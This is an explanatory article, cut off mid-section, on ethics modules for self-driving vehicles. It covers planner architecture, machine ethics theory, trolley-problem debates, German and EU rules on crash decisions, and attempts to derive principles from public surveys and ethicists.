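# Ethics modules for self-driving vehicles: encoding moral principles in software that monitors and advises the driving software

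## What an ethics module is and how a self-driving vehicle is controlled

An ethics module is a software component that represents moral principles explicitly and uses them to evaluate actions proposed by another part of the system. In a self-driving vehicle, that part is the driving software, which controls the vehicle by turning sensor readings into steering, acceleration and braking. Depending on the design, the module blocks a proposed action, ranks several of them, or sends a recommendation that the driving software can reject. The idea comes from machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science that studies how to make machines behave acceptably towards people. Researchers have tried most published designs only in simulation, on small robots or on paper.

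Public discussion has centred on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Ordinary driving raises lower-stakes moral questions far more often. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. It has to cross the centre line into the oncoming lane to leave a decent gap when passing.

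*CARE Drive A Framework for Evaluating Reason-Responsiveness of Vision Language Models* (2026) takes this situation from a real drive, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist for an extended period on a road whose double solid yellow lines prohibited crossing. Passing would have saved time and spared the cyclist the discomfort of a car close behind, but it would have broken the law and put any oncoming traffic at some risk. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) uses the same kind of encounter, and *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) looks at experts' reasons for passing and for following.

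### The driving software

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as the chain of separate parts that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite positioning supply raw readings, and a localisation layer compares them with a map to work out where the car is. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a class, position and velocity, and marks the area where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where each listed object will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecasts to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

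On the narrow road, perception might detect a bicycle 20 metres ahead moving at 15 km/h and a van in the other lane. Prediction would estimate that the bicycle will continue straight and the van will draw level in six seconds. Planning would then determine how the vehicle should respond.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into choosing the route to the destination, choosing a behaviour (follow, change lane, yield) and computing the short-term trajectory that carries out the behaviour. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey of the field, describes the later steps in more detail. The software selects a path, which is a sequence of poses, each consisting of a position and a heading (x, y, θ). It also selects a pose on that path about five seconds ahead and the speed the car should have there. It then computes a trajectory to that pose that the car can physically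 follow and the passengers will find comfortable. The planner is the part of the driving software that makes these choices for the next few seconds. It decides whether to pass the cyclist when it chooses a behaviour, and how wide and how fast to pass when it computes the trajectory. An ethics module that receives only one finished trajectory can advise against it but cannot compare it with alternatives.

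Object detection typically passes only a box and a class label to later stages, leaving out context that could improve their decisions, as Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. A module that receives the label "bicycle" cannot give extra room to a wobbling child, because nothing in its input distinguishes the child from a racing cyclist. Errors also carry through to later stages. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

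Nebot and Berrio Perez date a decisive shift away from the chain to 2024–2025, when end-to-end neural networks trained on driving data from large fleets began to outperform it. Version 12 of Tesla's system, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network running from camera input to vehicle controls. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and describes systems that keep an internal structure but train it around the final driving behaviour. A chain has obvious places to attach an ethics module because it provides a list of objects to read and a trajectory to check, but a single network may provide neither.

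### Value judgements already in the software

A vehicle without an ethics module still makes moral choices. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated vehicles distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, whether explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple policy such as braking does not avoid the question of how to distribute it. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm.

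Following distance is a simple example. A short gap gets the passengers home slightly sooner but puts the cyclist in more danger if the bicycle goes down, while a long gap may hold up the traffic behind. No setting removes all the risk, so whoever sets the distance accepts some risk on other people's behalf. At 100 km/h, a passenger car needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight, according to Goodall (2014) in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, and no software can accurately predict the movements of surrounding vehicles for that long at normal road distances.

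Anyone can read the numbers that open-source driving software uses. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* documents how that system steers around stopped objects. The software draws a box around the object with a buffer of 0.5 metres, then adds a hard margin that it always keeps and a soft margin that it can shrink when space is short. By default, a bicycle gets 0.3 metres of hard margin and up to 0.7 of soft margin, and a pedestrian gets 0.5 and up to 0.7. A car gets 0.2 and up to 0.3, but the hard margin rises to 0.7 if the car looks parked, since doors open and people climb out. So somebody decided that a person on foot should have 20 centimetres more guaranteed clearance than a person with a bicycle. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the software uses only the numbers.

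A setting in the same file controls whether the vehicle may use the oncoming lane. The default allows this, but only for passing stopped objects. According to the documentation, overtaking slow vehicles, such as bicycles, is a function still to be built, and although a user can force the manoeuvre by changing a parameter, nobody can guarantee its safety.

A companion tutorial, Autoware's *Tuning planning*, describes how engineers adapt the software to a small vehicle on a campus. They forbid the use of the oncoming lane, so the vehicle stops when it cannot fit past an obstacle. They cut the soft margin around cars from 0.5 to 0.3 metres so that it fits more often. They also switch off steering around pedestrians, because the campus has many of them. The tutorial treats these changes as tuning, which in a sense they are, but *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues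 that decisions about how to value the things on the road, and about who bears the risks of driving, have ethical components. It adds that a road user's exposure to risk should take account of how vulnerable that person is and whether the exposure is voluntary and consented to. The cyclist on the narrow road is more vulnerable than the passengers and never agreed to bear risk to keep them on schedule.

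### Implicit and explicit ethics

Most of the field uses terms from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Every self-driving vehicle is one, however it is programmed. For example, a robotaxi might prevent some drunk driving and put some taxi drivers out of work.

An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor's examples include cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and cash machines that must pay out the right amount. A car that brakes automatically in an emergency or leaves a fixed gap beside bicycles is also an implicit ethical agent.

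An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles and applies them to each situation, even when they conflict. A vehicle of this kind might store the principle that saving time never justifies a large added risk to an unprotected person. It would then use current speeds and distances to assess passing and following against that principle.

A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal human adult does. No vehicle is close to having all three. Moor thinks robot ethics should aim for explicit agents, because full agents may never exist and aiming only for implicit ones is "to be content with too little".

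An ethics module is an attempt to make a vehicle, or one of its components, an explicit ethical agent. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes an explicit agent as one whose normative premises appear directly in its programming or reasoning process. If an engineer added a comment to the file morally justifying the 0.3-metre gap setting, the car would still be an implicit agent, because the program never uses the comment. If the justification were an input, the program could produce a different gap in a case the engineer had not foreseen, and a log could record which principle led to it.

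Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, report the objection that such machines merely extend the envelope of safe behaviour and should be called "safety plus" rather than ethical. They answer that intention makes an act ethical, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This answer is weaker than it looks, because the designer of an airbag also had good intentions, so it defends implicit agents as much as explicit ones. Winfield and colleagues grant that the boundary between the two is controversial. The difference still matters to engineers in practice, because other people can read, dispute and change a principle written into the software.

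### Two families of principles

Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its results. In its commonest form, act utilitarianism, the right action is whichever one produces the greatest total well-being. An early program called Jeremy computed this directly, by adding up for everyone affected

total = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

and recommending the action with the highest total. For the car behind the cyclist, the sum would set minutes saved by several people against a small probability of a terrible injury to one. The method suits computers, but somebody has to choose the units, and adding everything together can treat individuals unfairly. Goodall gives the case of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. If the software minimises expected damage it will choose the one wearing a helmet, who is less likely to suffer a costly brain injury, and so riders who take precautions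 end up worse off for it.

Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it conforms to rules or duties, such as "do not cross a solid line" or "never pass a cyclist with less than a metre to spare". Rules are harder to program than they look. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that every exception makes a rule longer, and that two rules can conflict, in which case someone has to rank them. Computers also apply rules literally. Goodall imagines a car, strictly forbidden to harm humans, that does not brake before a collision because braking would give its occupants whiplash.

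Many designs mix the two, for instance by following rules until they conflict and then comparing outcomes. Goodall describes such a mix in radiation protection, where any exposure must be justified, planners optimise the total, and no individual may exceed a dose limit, even if that would improve the total. Goodall expects automated vehicles to need a similar combination. A third tradition, virtue ethics, is based on what a person of good character would do. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that machine ethics researchers seldom use it, partly because it is unclear what the character of a machine would be.

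### Getting principles into a machine

Developers can put moral principles into software in three ways. A *top-down* approach translates existing principles into code. The software behaves predictably, but the translation can lose or distort the principles' meaning. In a *bottom-up* approach, the machine learns from examples, such as a few thousand overtaking manoeuvres that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It can learn distinctions that nobody wrote down, but it can also learn wrong ones or fail on cases unlike its training data. A *hybrid* approach combines the two. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the machine starts with a set of rules or values and modifies them through learning. A car might start with a written minimum gap for cyclists and learn from examples how much more to leave in rain or on a hill.

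Several top-down designs use a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that keeps separate records of its beliefs (current information about the world), desires (goals it could pursue) and intentions (plans it has committed to carrying out). For the car, a belief might be that the oncoming lane is clear for 150 metres, a desire might be to reach the destination, and an intention might be to follow the cyclist to the end of the bend and then pass. These terms need not mean that the program has a mind. Moor takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the point that people can usefully predict what a complex program will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, without supposing that it has any.

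Designers also have to decide whether to keep ethical reasoning in one component or spread it through the whole system. An ethics module is, by definition, a single component, which receives proposals from the rest of the software and checks them. In the alternative design, moral considerations also affect which objects the software tracks, which goals it adopts and which plans it generates. A single component is easier to inspect, test and replace, but it can only select from the options it receives. If the planner never generates a slow, wide pass, for example, a separate module cannot select one. Spreading ethical reasoning through the system removes that limit, but leaves an inspector with no single place to look.

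### A short history

The phrase "machine ethics" goes back at least to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop, but researchers first met to discuss building such machines at a symposium in 2005. The programs of those years only advised people. Jeremy weighed pleasures, using estimates of intensity, duration and probability that its user typed in. The same team then built W.D., which weighed duties instead, and MedEthEx, which applied duties from medical ethics. Both adjusted their judgements to match those of experts. Goodall also describes a US Army project called the Metric of Evil, which added up the evil in each consequence of a battlefield action and tuned the weights until the output agreed with a panel.

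Ethics software moved from advising people to restraining machines with Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component for military robots that can block an action before the robot carries it out. Winfield and colleagues call it the earliest proposal for a practical governor and note that Arkin did not test it on real robots. By 2019 they could count only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. One robot guarded a prisoner of war in a test scenario, another declined instructions that would damage it, and a third mediated between a patient and a healthcare adviser. Winfield and colleagues describe all five as very limited and far from practical use. Designs on paper were more common. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines in the literature up to 2020, including some that had not been built but were described in enough detail to build.

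Proposals for vehicles followed in the 2010s. In an early one, a 2014 chapter, Goodall argued from the kind of case described above, in which a driver who crosses a yellow line to give a cyclist more room is already making an ethical decision. Goodall did not offer a finished design, but thought the existing programs showed that a computer could solve some ethical problems automatically, though they needed much more work on calibration and on handling uncertainty. Jeremy's user supplied the probabilities, whereas a car behind a cyclist has to estimate them from its own sensors while it is moving.

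## Deciding whether a vehicle needs explicit ethical reasoning

A builder can handle the ethics of driving with fixed settings, such as Autoware's passing margins, or add a module that reasons about ethical principles while the car is moving. The module takes computing time, needs its own testing and will sometimes be wrong, so adding it is justified only if it does something that fixed settings cannot. Philosophers and transport researchers disagree about whether it does, and they argue mostly from imagined cases.

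### Moral choices in ordinary driving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, who spent their lab meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. The question was harder than he had expected. He explains in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that a car moving faster than walking pace cannot always avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get somewhere.

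The choice of speed can determine whether a car stops in time. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. Under hard braking of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 5 metres and one travelling at 50 km/h in about 14. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead and the brakes act at once, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one hits the child at about 26 km/h.

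One driver who takes crosswalks a little fast endangers few people, but the same habit in software affects every crosswalk the fleet uses. Himmelreich writes that "algorithms become policy." Copying human drivers doesn't avoid the problem, because they treat people unequally. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed waiting black pedestrians as white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross.

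Traffic rules can also conflict with good sense. Goodall borrows a case from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a tree branch blocks one lane. With no oncoming traffic, a reasonable driver crosses the double yellow line to go around it, but a car that strictly follows the law waits until somebody clears the branch. Lawmakers could add an exception, but they would then have to define "obstruction" and "safe" in terms a computer can apply, even though its perception is always somewhat uncertain.

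Builders also set priorities in less obvious ways, for example by choosing cameras or ultrasonic sensors over laser scanners, which cost more but work better in rain (Holstein, 2018, *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*). Companies seldom state their priorities as bluntly as Mercedes did at the 2016 Paris motor show, where a representative said that its self-driving cars would always put their owners first (Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*).

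All of this shows that people make moral choices when they build a car, but not that the car should reason about those choices. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out that people make the morally important decisions in advance, when they plan how the car will respond, and that the car only carries them out. The Stanford engineers, for example, could agree on a crosswalk speed and write it into a file. The case for a module therefore also depends on situations varying too much for people to settle the answers beforehand.

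### Crash dilemmas and the trolley problem

Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated public and academic discussion. This is largely because of the comparison with the trolley problem. Philosophers usually present that problem as a pair of cases. In one, diverting a trolley would save five people but kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man, and the philosophical problem is to explain the difference.

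Nyholm and Smids describe a vehicle version of the trolley problem. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car calculates that the collision will kill all five unless it swerves onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids find important differences between this case and the trolley problem.

The trolley problem differs from designing a self-driving car in who decides and when. The bystander at the switch is alone and has seconds to act on a handful of facts. Groups of people plan a car's response long in advance and can take many features of a situation into account. The two cases also differ in how they treat responsibility. Philosophy teachers tell students to ignore the question of who would go to prison, but a manufacturer has to consider it.

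The remaining difference is that the bystander at the switch knows what each choice will do, while the vehicle has to estimate it, and the estimates can reverse the answer. Suppose the collision would kill each of the five passengers with a probability of 0.3, and swerving would kill the pedestrian with a probability of 0.8 but leave the passengers unhurt. Staying in lane then results in 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 expected deaths, against 0.8 for swerving. If there is an even chance that the truck driver will steer back in time, the expected deaths from staying fall to 0.75, and swerving becomes the worse choice.

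Nyholm reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both think the comparison with the trolley problem also leaves out fault. Everyone on the trolley tracks is equally innocent, but on a road one person may have caused the danger by behaving recklessly, and it can seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk. To apply this principle, a car would have to recognise recklessness from a second or two of sensor data.

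Some critics think the dilemmas disappear. Rebecca Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the best response to all of them is an emergency stop, because a tyre has limited grip and swerving uses some of what braking needs. Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash would also have no time for a meaningful choice. In reply, Geoff Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly but is still useful for theory. On this view, thinking about unlikely crashes helps people work out their priorities.

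Keeling's reply justifies discussing trolley cases in a seminar, but it gives a builder little reason to install software for them. If Davnall is right, the car needs good brakes and a rule to use them. The builder must still choose the approach speed, because it determines whether braking will be enough. Nyholm and Smids reject only the analogy with trolley cases, and still hold that leaving a car unprepared for such crashes would be an unacceptable omission.

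### Whether safety engineering and the law are enough

Goodall thinks automated vehicles will probably crash sometimes, even with perfect equipment. If they never crashed, nobody would have to decide how they distribute the risk of crashing. In robotics, an *inevitable collision state* is a position and speed from which every possible movement ends in a crash. A car in traffic can reduce its chance of entering one but can't eliminate it. For example, some drivers approach a stopped queue at speed and move into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until they turn, their cars look like cars about to hit the queue, so a vehicle that tried to guarantee safety would have to take evasive action many times a day. Removing human drivers would not prevent every crash either. In 2000, the United States had 256,000 crashes involving wildlife and 51,000 involving cyclists.

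Another objection is that a car only needs to obey the law. Goodall concedes that this would work if lawmakers wrote enough laws, and wrote them precisely enough for a computer to follow, but he thinks current law falls far short. Obeying the law is also not enough when the car is not at fault. A pedestrian who steps out carelessly may be to blame for a collision, but the car should still try to protect that person.

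The objection Goodall takes most seriously is that work on ethics could delay a technology that saves lives. One answer is that the public might reject a fall in total deaths if fewer car occupants but more cyclists were killed. Goodall also answered, in 2014, that the safety benefits were speculative, but that reply is much weaker now. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Delay therefore does measurable harm, at least where such vehicles would replace human drivers, so a module that held up deployment would have to prevent a lot of harm to be worth including. The first answer still holds, because a single percentage doesn't show which road users became safer.

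### The dispute over moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue more broadly against artificial moral agents in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define these as robots that reason morally, without live human input, about more than safety and security. They reject every reason they find for building them and call for a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan respond point by point in *Making Moral Machines*, often using vehicles as the example.

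Machine ethicists often say that machines capable of moral reasoning are inevitable, because robots will work where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins offer a counterexample in Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack. It works in a life-and-death setting, yet the operator makes every decision. Formosa and Ryan accept the example but say it doesn't apply to emergency braking, where there is no time to consult anyone.

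Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, yet nobody proposes giving either machine moral reasoning. If the aim is to avoid injury, they say, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. Formosa and Ryan reply that aiming for safety doesn't determine whose safety comes first, which seems to be the central issue. A lift door that stays open is safer for everyone in the doorway. But a car that passes a cyclist widely is safer for the cyclist and more dangerous for people in an oncoming van, so an instruction to make the car safe is incomplete.

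Another argument for moral machines is that complex robots will meet situations their designers did not foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but its moves can do no harm. Robbins later suggested restricting self-driving cars to zones with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside the zones with human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car inside a zone could still break down in front of another.

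Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it is inconsistent to expect the public to trust a machine whose actions nobody can predict. Formosa and Ryan partly agree, since a machine that adapts its behaviour on ethical grounds may be harder to predict than a simple one. This should worry builders, because a cyclist can get used to a car that always leaves the same gap but may be unnerved by one that recalculates the gap each time.

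Formosa and Ryan are less convincing when they argue that software could decide better than people in an emergency. A human driver reacts by instinct, while software might have time to consider the morals of the situation, which they regard as better in itself. But this is no improvement if the software applies a poor principle. Their example of an explicit ethical agent is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They call the example simplistic, and a plain emergency stop would probably do less harm.

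Machine ethicists disagree about using these systems. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects eight researchers' separate replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Adam Poulsen would let a machine make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations, and thinks safe design is enough for something like a surgical robot. Susan and Michael Anderson, whose early programs learned from experts' judgements, would keep people in charge where the ethics is in dispute. Alan Winfield, who studies whether a computer can model moral behaviour, doubts that it is wise to use such machines in the real world.

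Neither side reports a trial comparing vehicles with and without an ethics module. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a good case against giving moral reasoning to every machine that could hurt someone, and Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs none. The two sides still disagree about a smaller class of machines that must divide risk between people faster than anyone can supervise, and cars are the clearest example.

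### What companies and robotaxis have done

Companies have so far treated failures on the road mainly as engineering problems. Nyholm describes how they responded to three early crashes. After one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, Google promised software that would better predict how buses behave. Later that year, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the man in the car. Tesla promised better sensing. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber suspended its testing there. An ethics module would have done little for the Tesla driver, since it cannot take into account a truck that the car has not detected.

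Concerns in 2026 have more to do with rules and authority. In July the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A robotaxi with an excellent crash record can still delay an ambulance. Later that month the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky, who reports both announcements in an opinion piece, adds that crash statistics leave out vehicles that block bicycle lanes or pass school buses.

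Tsipursky wants manufacturers to identify situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or with the safety of people outside the vehicle, and to demonstrate what the vehicle does in each. The proposal would also limit what remote operators can authorise and require a log of their actions. This is one writer's argument for tested procedures, and it does not mention moral reasoning. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car needs to recognise the officer and give the gesture priority over the signal, which it can do with a fixed ranking.

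The Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist is harder to fix this way, because a general rule allowing cars to cross double yellow lines would be dangerous.

### When a module earns its cost

Formosa and Ryan propose that a machine may need moral reasoning when inaction would allow harm, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value such as autonomy. They add that leaving the judgement to a human must be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Driving meets these conditions every day. But Autoware's bicycle margin is a constant, and it also trades one person's safety against other people's convenience. A builder can use the conditions to identify moral choices, but still has to decide whether a constant can handle them.

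Often one can, or a short formula can. At the crosswalk, engineers could require

v ≤ √(2ad)

where d is the distance to the nearest spot from which someone could step out. With a parked van 10 metres ahead and the same hard braking as before, the limit is about 43 km/h, less an allowance for the system's reaction time. People have to decide how hard the car may brake and how much allowance to make, but once they have, the planner needs no moral reasoning to obey. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe distances, works in a similar way. Emergency stops also belong with fixed requirements, because another component in the loop could delay the brakes.

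An ethics module is easier to justify when the right action depends on several interacting considerations. When the car is behind the cyclist, these include how long it has been following, how far ahead the oncoming lane is clear, what the law allows and how uneasy the cyclist seems. Engineers could write an exception for each combination, but the list would soon become hard to check. Even then, the module is worth adding only if the perception system supplies the facts its principles refer to and the planner offers more than one option. It is more useful where a regulator or the public will want to read the reasons for a decision and change the principles.

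Engineers can test whether a vehicle needs explicit ethical reasoning before they write an ethics module. They would collect recorded encounters, ask reviewers what the car should have done in each, and look for fixed planner settings that reproduce the answers. If they find settings that also match the reviewers' answers on encounters they had set aside, the planner needs only those settings. If every adjustment that corrects one case makes another wrong, and the reviewers can explain why the cases differ, their explanations are a first draft of the principles a module would need.

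## Choosing the principles and reconciling those who disagree

A different panel of reviewers might explain the same encounters differently, and so give a builder different principles. Cyclists would probably accept less risk from overtaking cars than commuters would. Even one person can want different things in different roles. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that people, as pedestrians, prefer a car that would hit a wall and kill its one passenger rather than kill several people on foot, but would not want to buy that car.

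The stakeholders, meaning the parties whose norms or interests the module represents, include regulators, the manufacturer, the passengers and other people on the road. Liao and colleagues argue that no stakeholder should define acceptable behaviour alone, because the rules would favour whoever wrote them. A builder can look for principles in ethics codes and law, public surveys, the judgements of professional ethicists, or settings that passengers choose. The builder has to start with the law, because only the law can keep a vehicle off the road.

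### Ethics codes and law

Germany has gone furthest in turning an ethics code into law. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 guidelines for automated driving, which put human life above animals and property. For unavoidable accidents, guideline 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission doubted that anyone could program a choice between one life and another in a way that was beyond ethical dispute.

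The guidelines had no legal force, but in 2021 the German parliament wrote part of them into the Road Traffic Act. Under section 1e, developers must design a driverless vehicle to avoid and reduce harm, and to give human life the highest priority when some damage is unavoidable. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, explains that since 2017 the act has allowed systems that let the driver look away but require them to take over when asked. Since 2021 it has also allowed driverless vehicles within operating areas that the authorities approve. Under the act, as reprinted in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g*, a system of the kind allowed since 2017 must be able to obey the traffic rules, and the driver must be able to override it at any time. A separate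 regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), details the approval procedure for driverless vehicles. Parliament last amended it in May 2026.

Few vehicles on German roads have had to meet these requirements. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their systems of the 2017 kind, which the research service attributes to high costs and low demand. Driverless services were still mostly pilots in September 2026, according to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026), though Waymo had just announced test drives in Munich.

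In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations covering safety, privacy, explainability and responsibility. The group recommended that developers redress inequalities in vulnerability between road users, which would favour the cyclist over the people in the car behind. It also recommended that policymakers investigate when an automated vehicle might break a traffic rule, as in the case of the double solid line.

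These recommendations are advisory, but the EU's 2022 type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles is binding. Its ban on weighing people by personal characteristics closely resembles the German one. It also prohibits prioritising the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside, so a manufacturer could not lawfully keep the promise a Mercedes representative made in 2016 to put the car's owners first. In May 2026, the research service reported that driverless vehicles could still get EU approval only in small series of up to 1,500.

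Other official texts give a module less to work with:

- UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping with a driver ready to take over. It requires the system to cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, but has no rule for choosing between people. UN negotiators have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving.
- The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole act in operation in the second half of 2027.
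- China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for research on driving automation in 2025. They are guidance for developers and do not replace the approval rules.

The codes and the binding rules share a few prohibitions, most of which concern crashes a vehicle can no longer avoid. They do not specify how long a car should wait behind a cyclist or how much discomfort justifies crossing a painted line, so a builder who adopts all of them still has to find principles for most driving.

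### Turning a clause into a test

Even a clear prohibition has to be made more specific before an engineer can test it. The ban on distinguishing people by personal features such as age and sex, for example, applies only when every available trajectory endangers somebody. The perception system still has to report age, because German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and older people. An engineer could therefore let the planner use age when it sets speeds and gaps, but withhold it from the part of the module that compares unavoidable harms.

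The engineer then needs a list of features the module must not use. Age, sex and constitution are already on it, but a module could infer them from height, walking speed or a wheelchair. The ban may not cover a helmet, which is equipment and not part of a person's constitution, yet in Goodall's example, software that minimises damage hits the motorcyclist who is wearing one. The builder should therefore record whether the module may take helmets into account.

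The test itself can use pairs of simulated scenes. In each pair, the positions, speeds and predicted movements are identical, and only a personal feature differs. One scene might have a pedestrian aged 30 and the other a pedestrian aged 75. The requirement could read:

*For every pair of scenes s and s′ in which all trajectories endanger someone, the module selects the same trajectory in both. If it scores trajectories, then J(τ, s) = J(τ, s′) for every trajectory τ, where J is the score.*

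The condition on scores is stricter because it catches a small weighting for age that does not affect the choice in one scene but could change it in another.

A module can fail this test even if nobody meant to discriminate, because older people are more likely to die from the same impact. If the software estimates a 10 per cent chance of death for the younger pedestrian at a given speed and 30 per cent for the older one, it will tend to steer towards the younger person to minimise risk. Using 20 per cent for both passes the test, but it underestimates the danger to the older pedestrian and overestimates it for the younger one. The wording of the ban doesn't settle whether an accurate injury estimate counts as weighing people by age, so the builder would need an answer from the approval authority.

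### Public surveys

The best-known attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, an online game in many languages, which LaCroix (2022) describes and criticises in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. Each screen showed a self-driving car that could not avoid a crash, and the player chose between two outcomes. The researchers varied who would die, so that players chose between people and pets, passengers and pedestrians, larger and smaller groups, and pedestrians crossing legally and jaywalkers. Players also chose between men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, and people of high and low social status. Some screens included a doctor, a criminal or a pregnant woman.

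When the researchers published their results in 2018, they had nearly 40 million data points. Worldwide, players tended to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and younger people over older ones. A German or European builder could not use the preference for the young or the answers about sex and fitness, because the law prohibits those comparisons.

Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, said the purpose was purely descriptive. But soon afterwards Awad and two other members of the team joined Noothigattu and colleagues in proposing *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). Their method uses each player's answers to model that player's preferences, including in cases the player never saw, and then combines the individual models into one. When the car meets a dilemma, the combined model predicts which option the players would collectively choose, and the car takes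 it. Noothigattu and colleagues built the system from the answers of about 1.3 million people.

LaCroix objects that the proposal uses survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. A program that scores well on a benchmark built from the Moral Machine's data matches the average player's choices, but those choices may still be wrong. LaCroix also cites Etienne, who argues that the method relies on what is socially acceptable rather than what is fair, and that opinions about such dilemmas may change considerably over time. Most of the answers came from people with easy internet access, and collecting more would not necessarily help, because the answers would still reflect existing inequalities.

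A simple majority vote also gives the minority's view no effect, however large the sample. If 51 per cent of players would spare one kind of person and 49 per cent the other, every car in the fleet will spare the first kind every time. Majorities in a legislature can override minorities in a similar way, but constitutions and courts limit them, and the ban on using personal features is a limit of this kind.

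These are good reasons not to let the data decide, but weaker reasons not to ask the public anything. LaCroix mainly objects to trolley-style dilemmas, which philosophers designed for purposes other than checking software. A survey about ordinary driving could ask cyclists how close a following car has to be before they feel threatened. Nobody else is better placed to answer that, and a builder could use the result as evidence about harm without treating it as a vote.

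### Professional ethicists

A builder can also learn principles from experts. GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson, derives a general principle from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. As Dennis and Fisher explain in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the program describes each possible action by its ethical features, such as harm or loss of privacy. Each feature has a duty to minimise or maximise it, and the program scores each action on how well it meets each duty. To compare two actions, GenEth subtracts one set of scores from the other. The learned principle is a set of inequalities that divide the possible differences into regions, and in each region one of the two actions is preferable.

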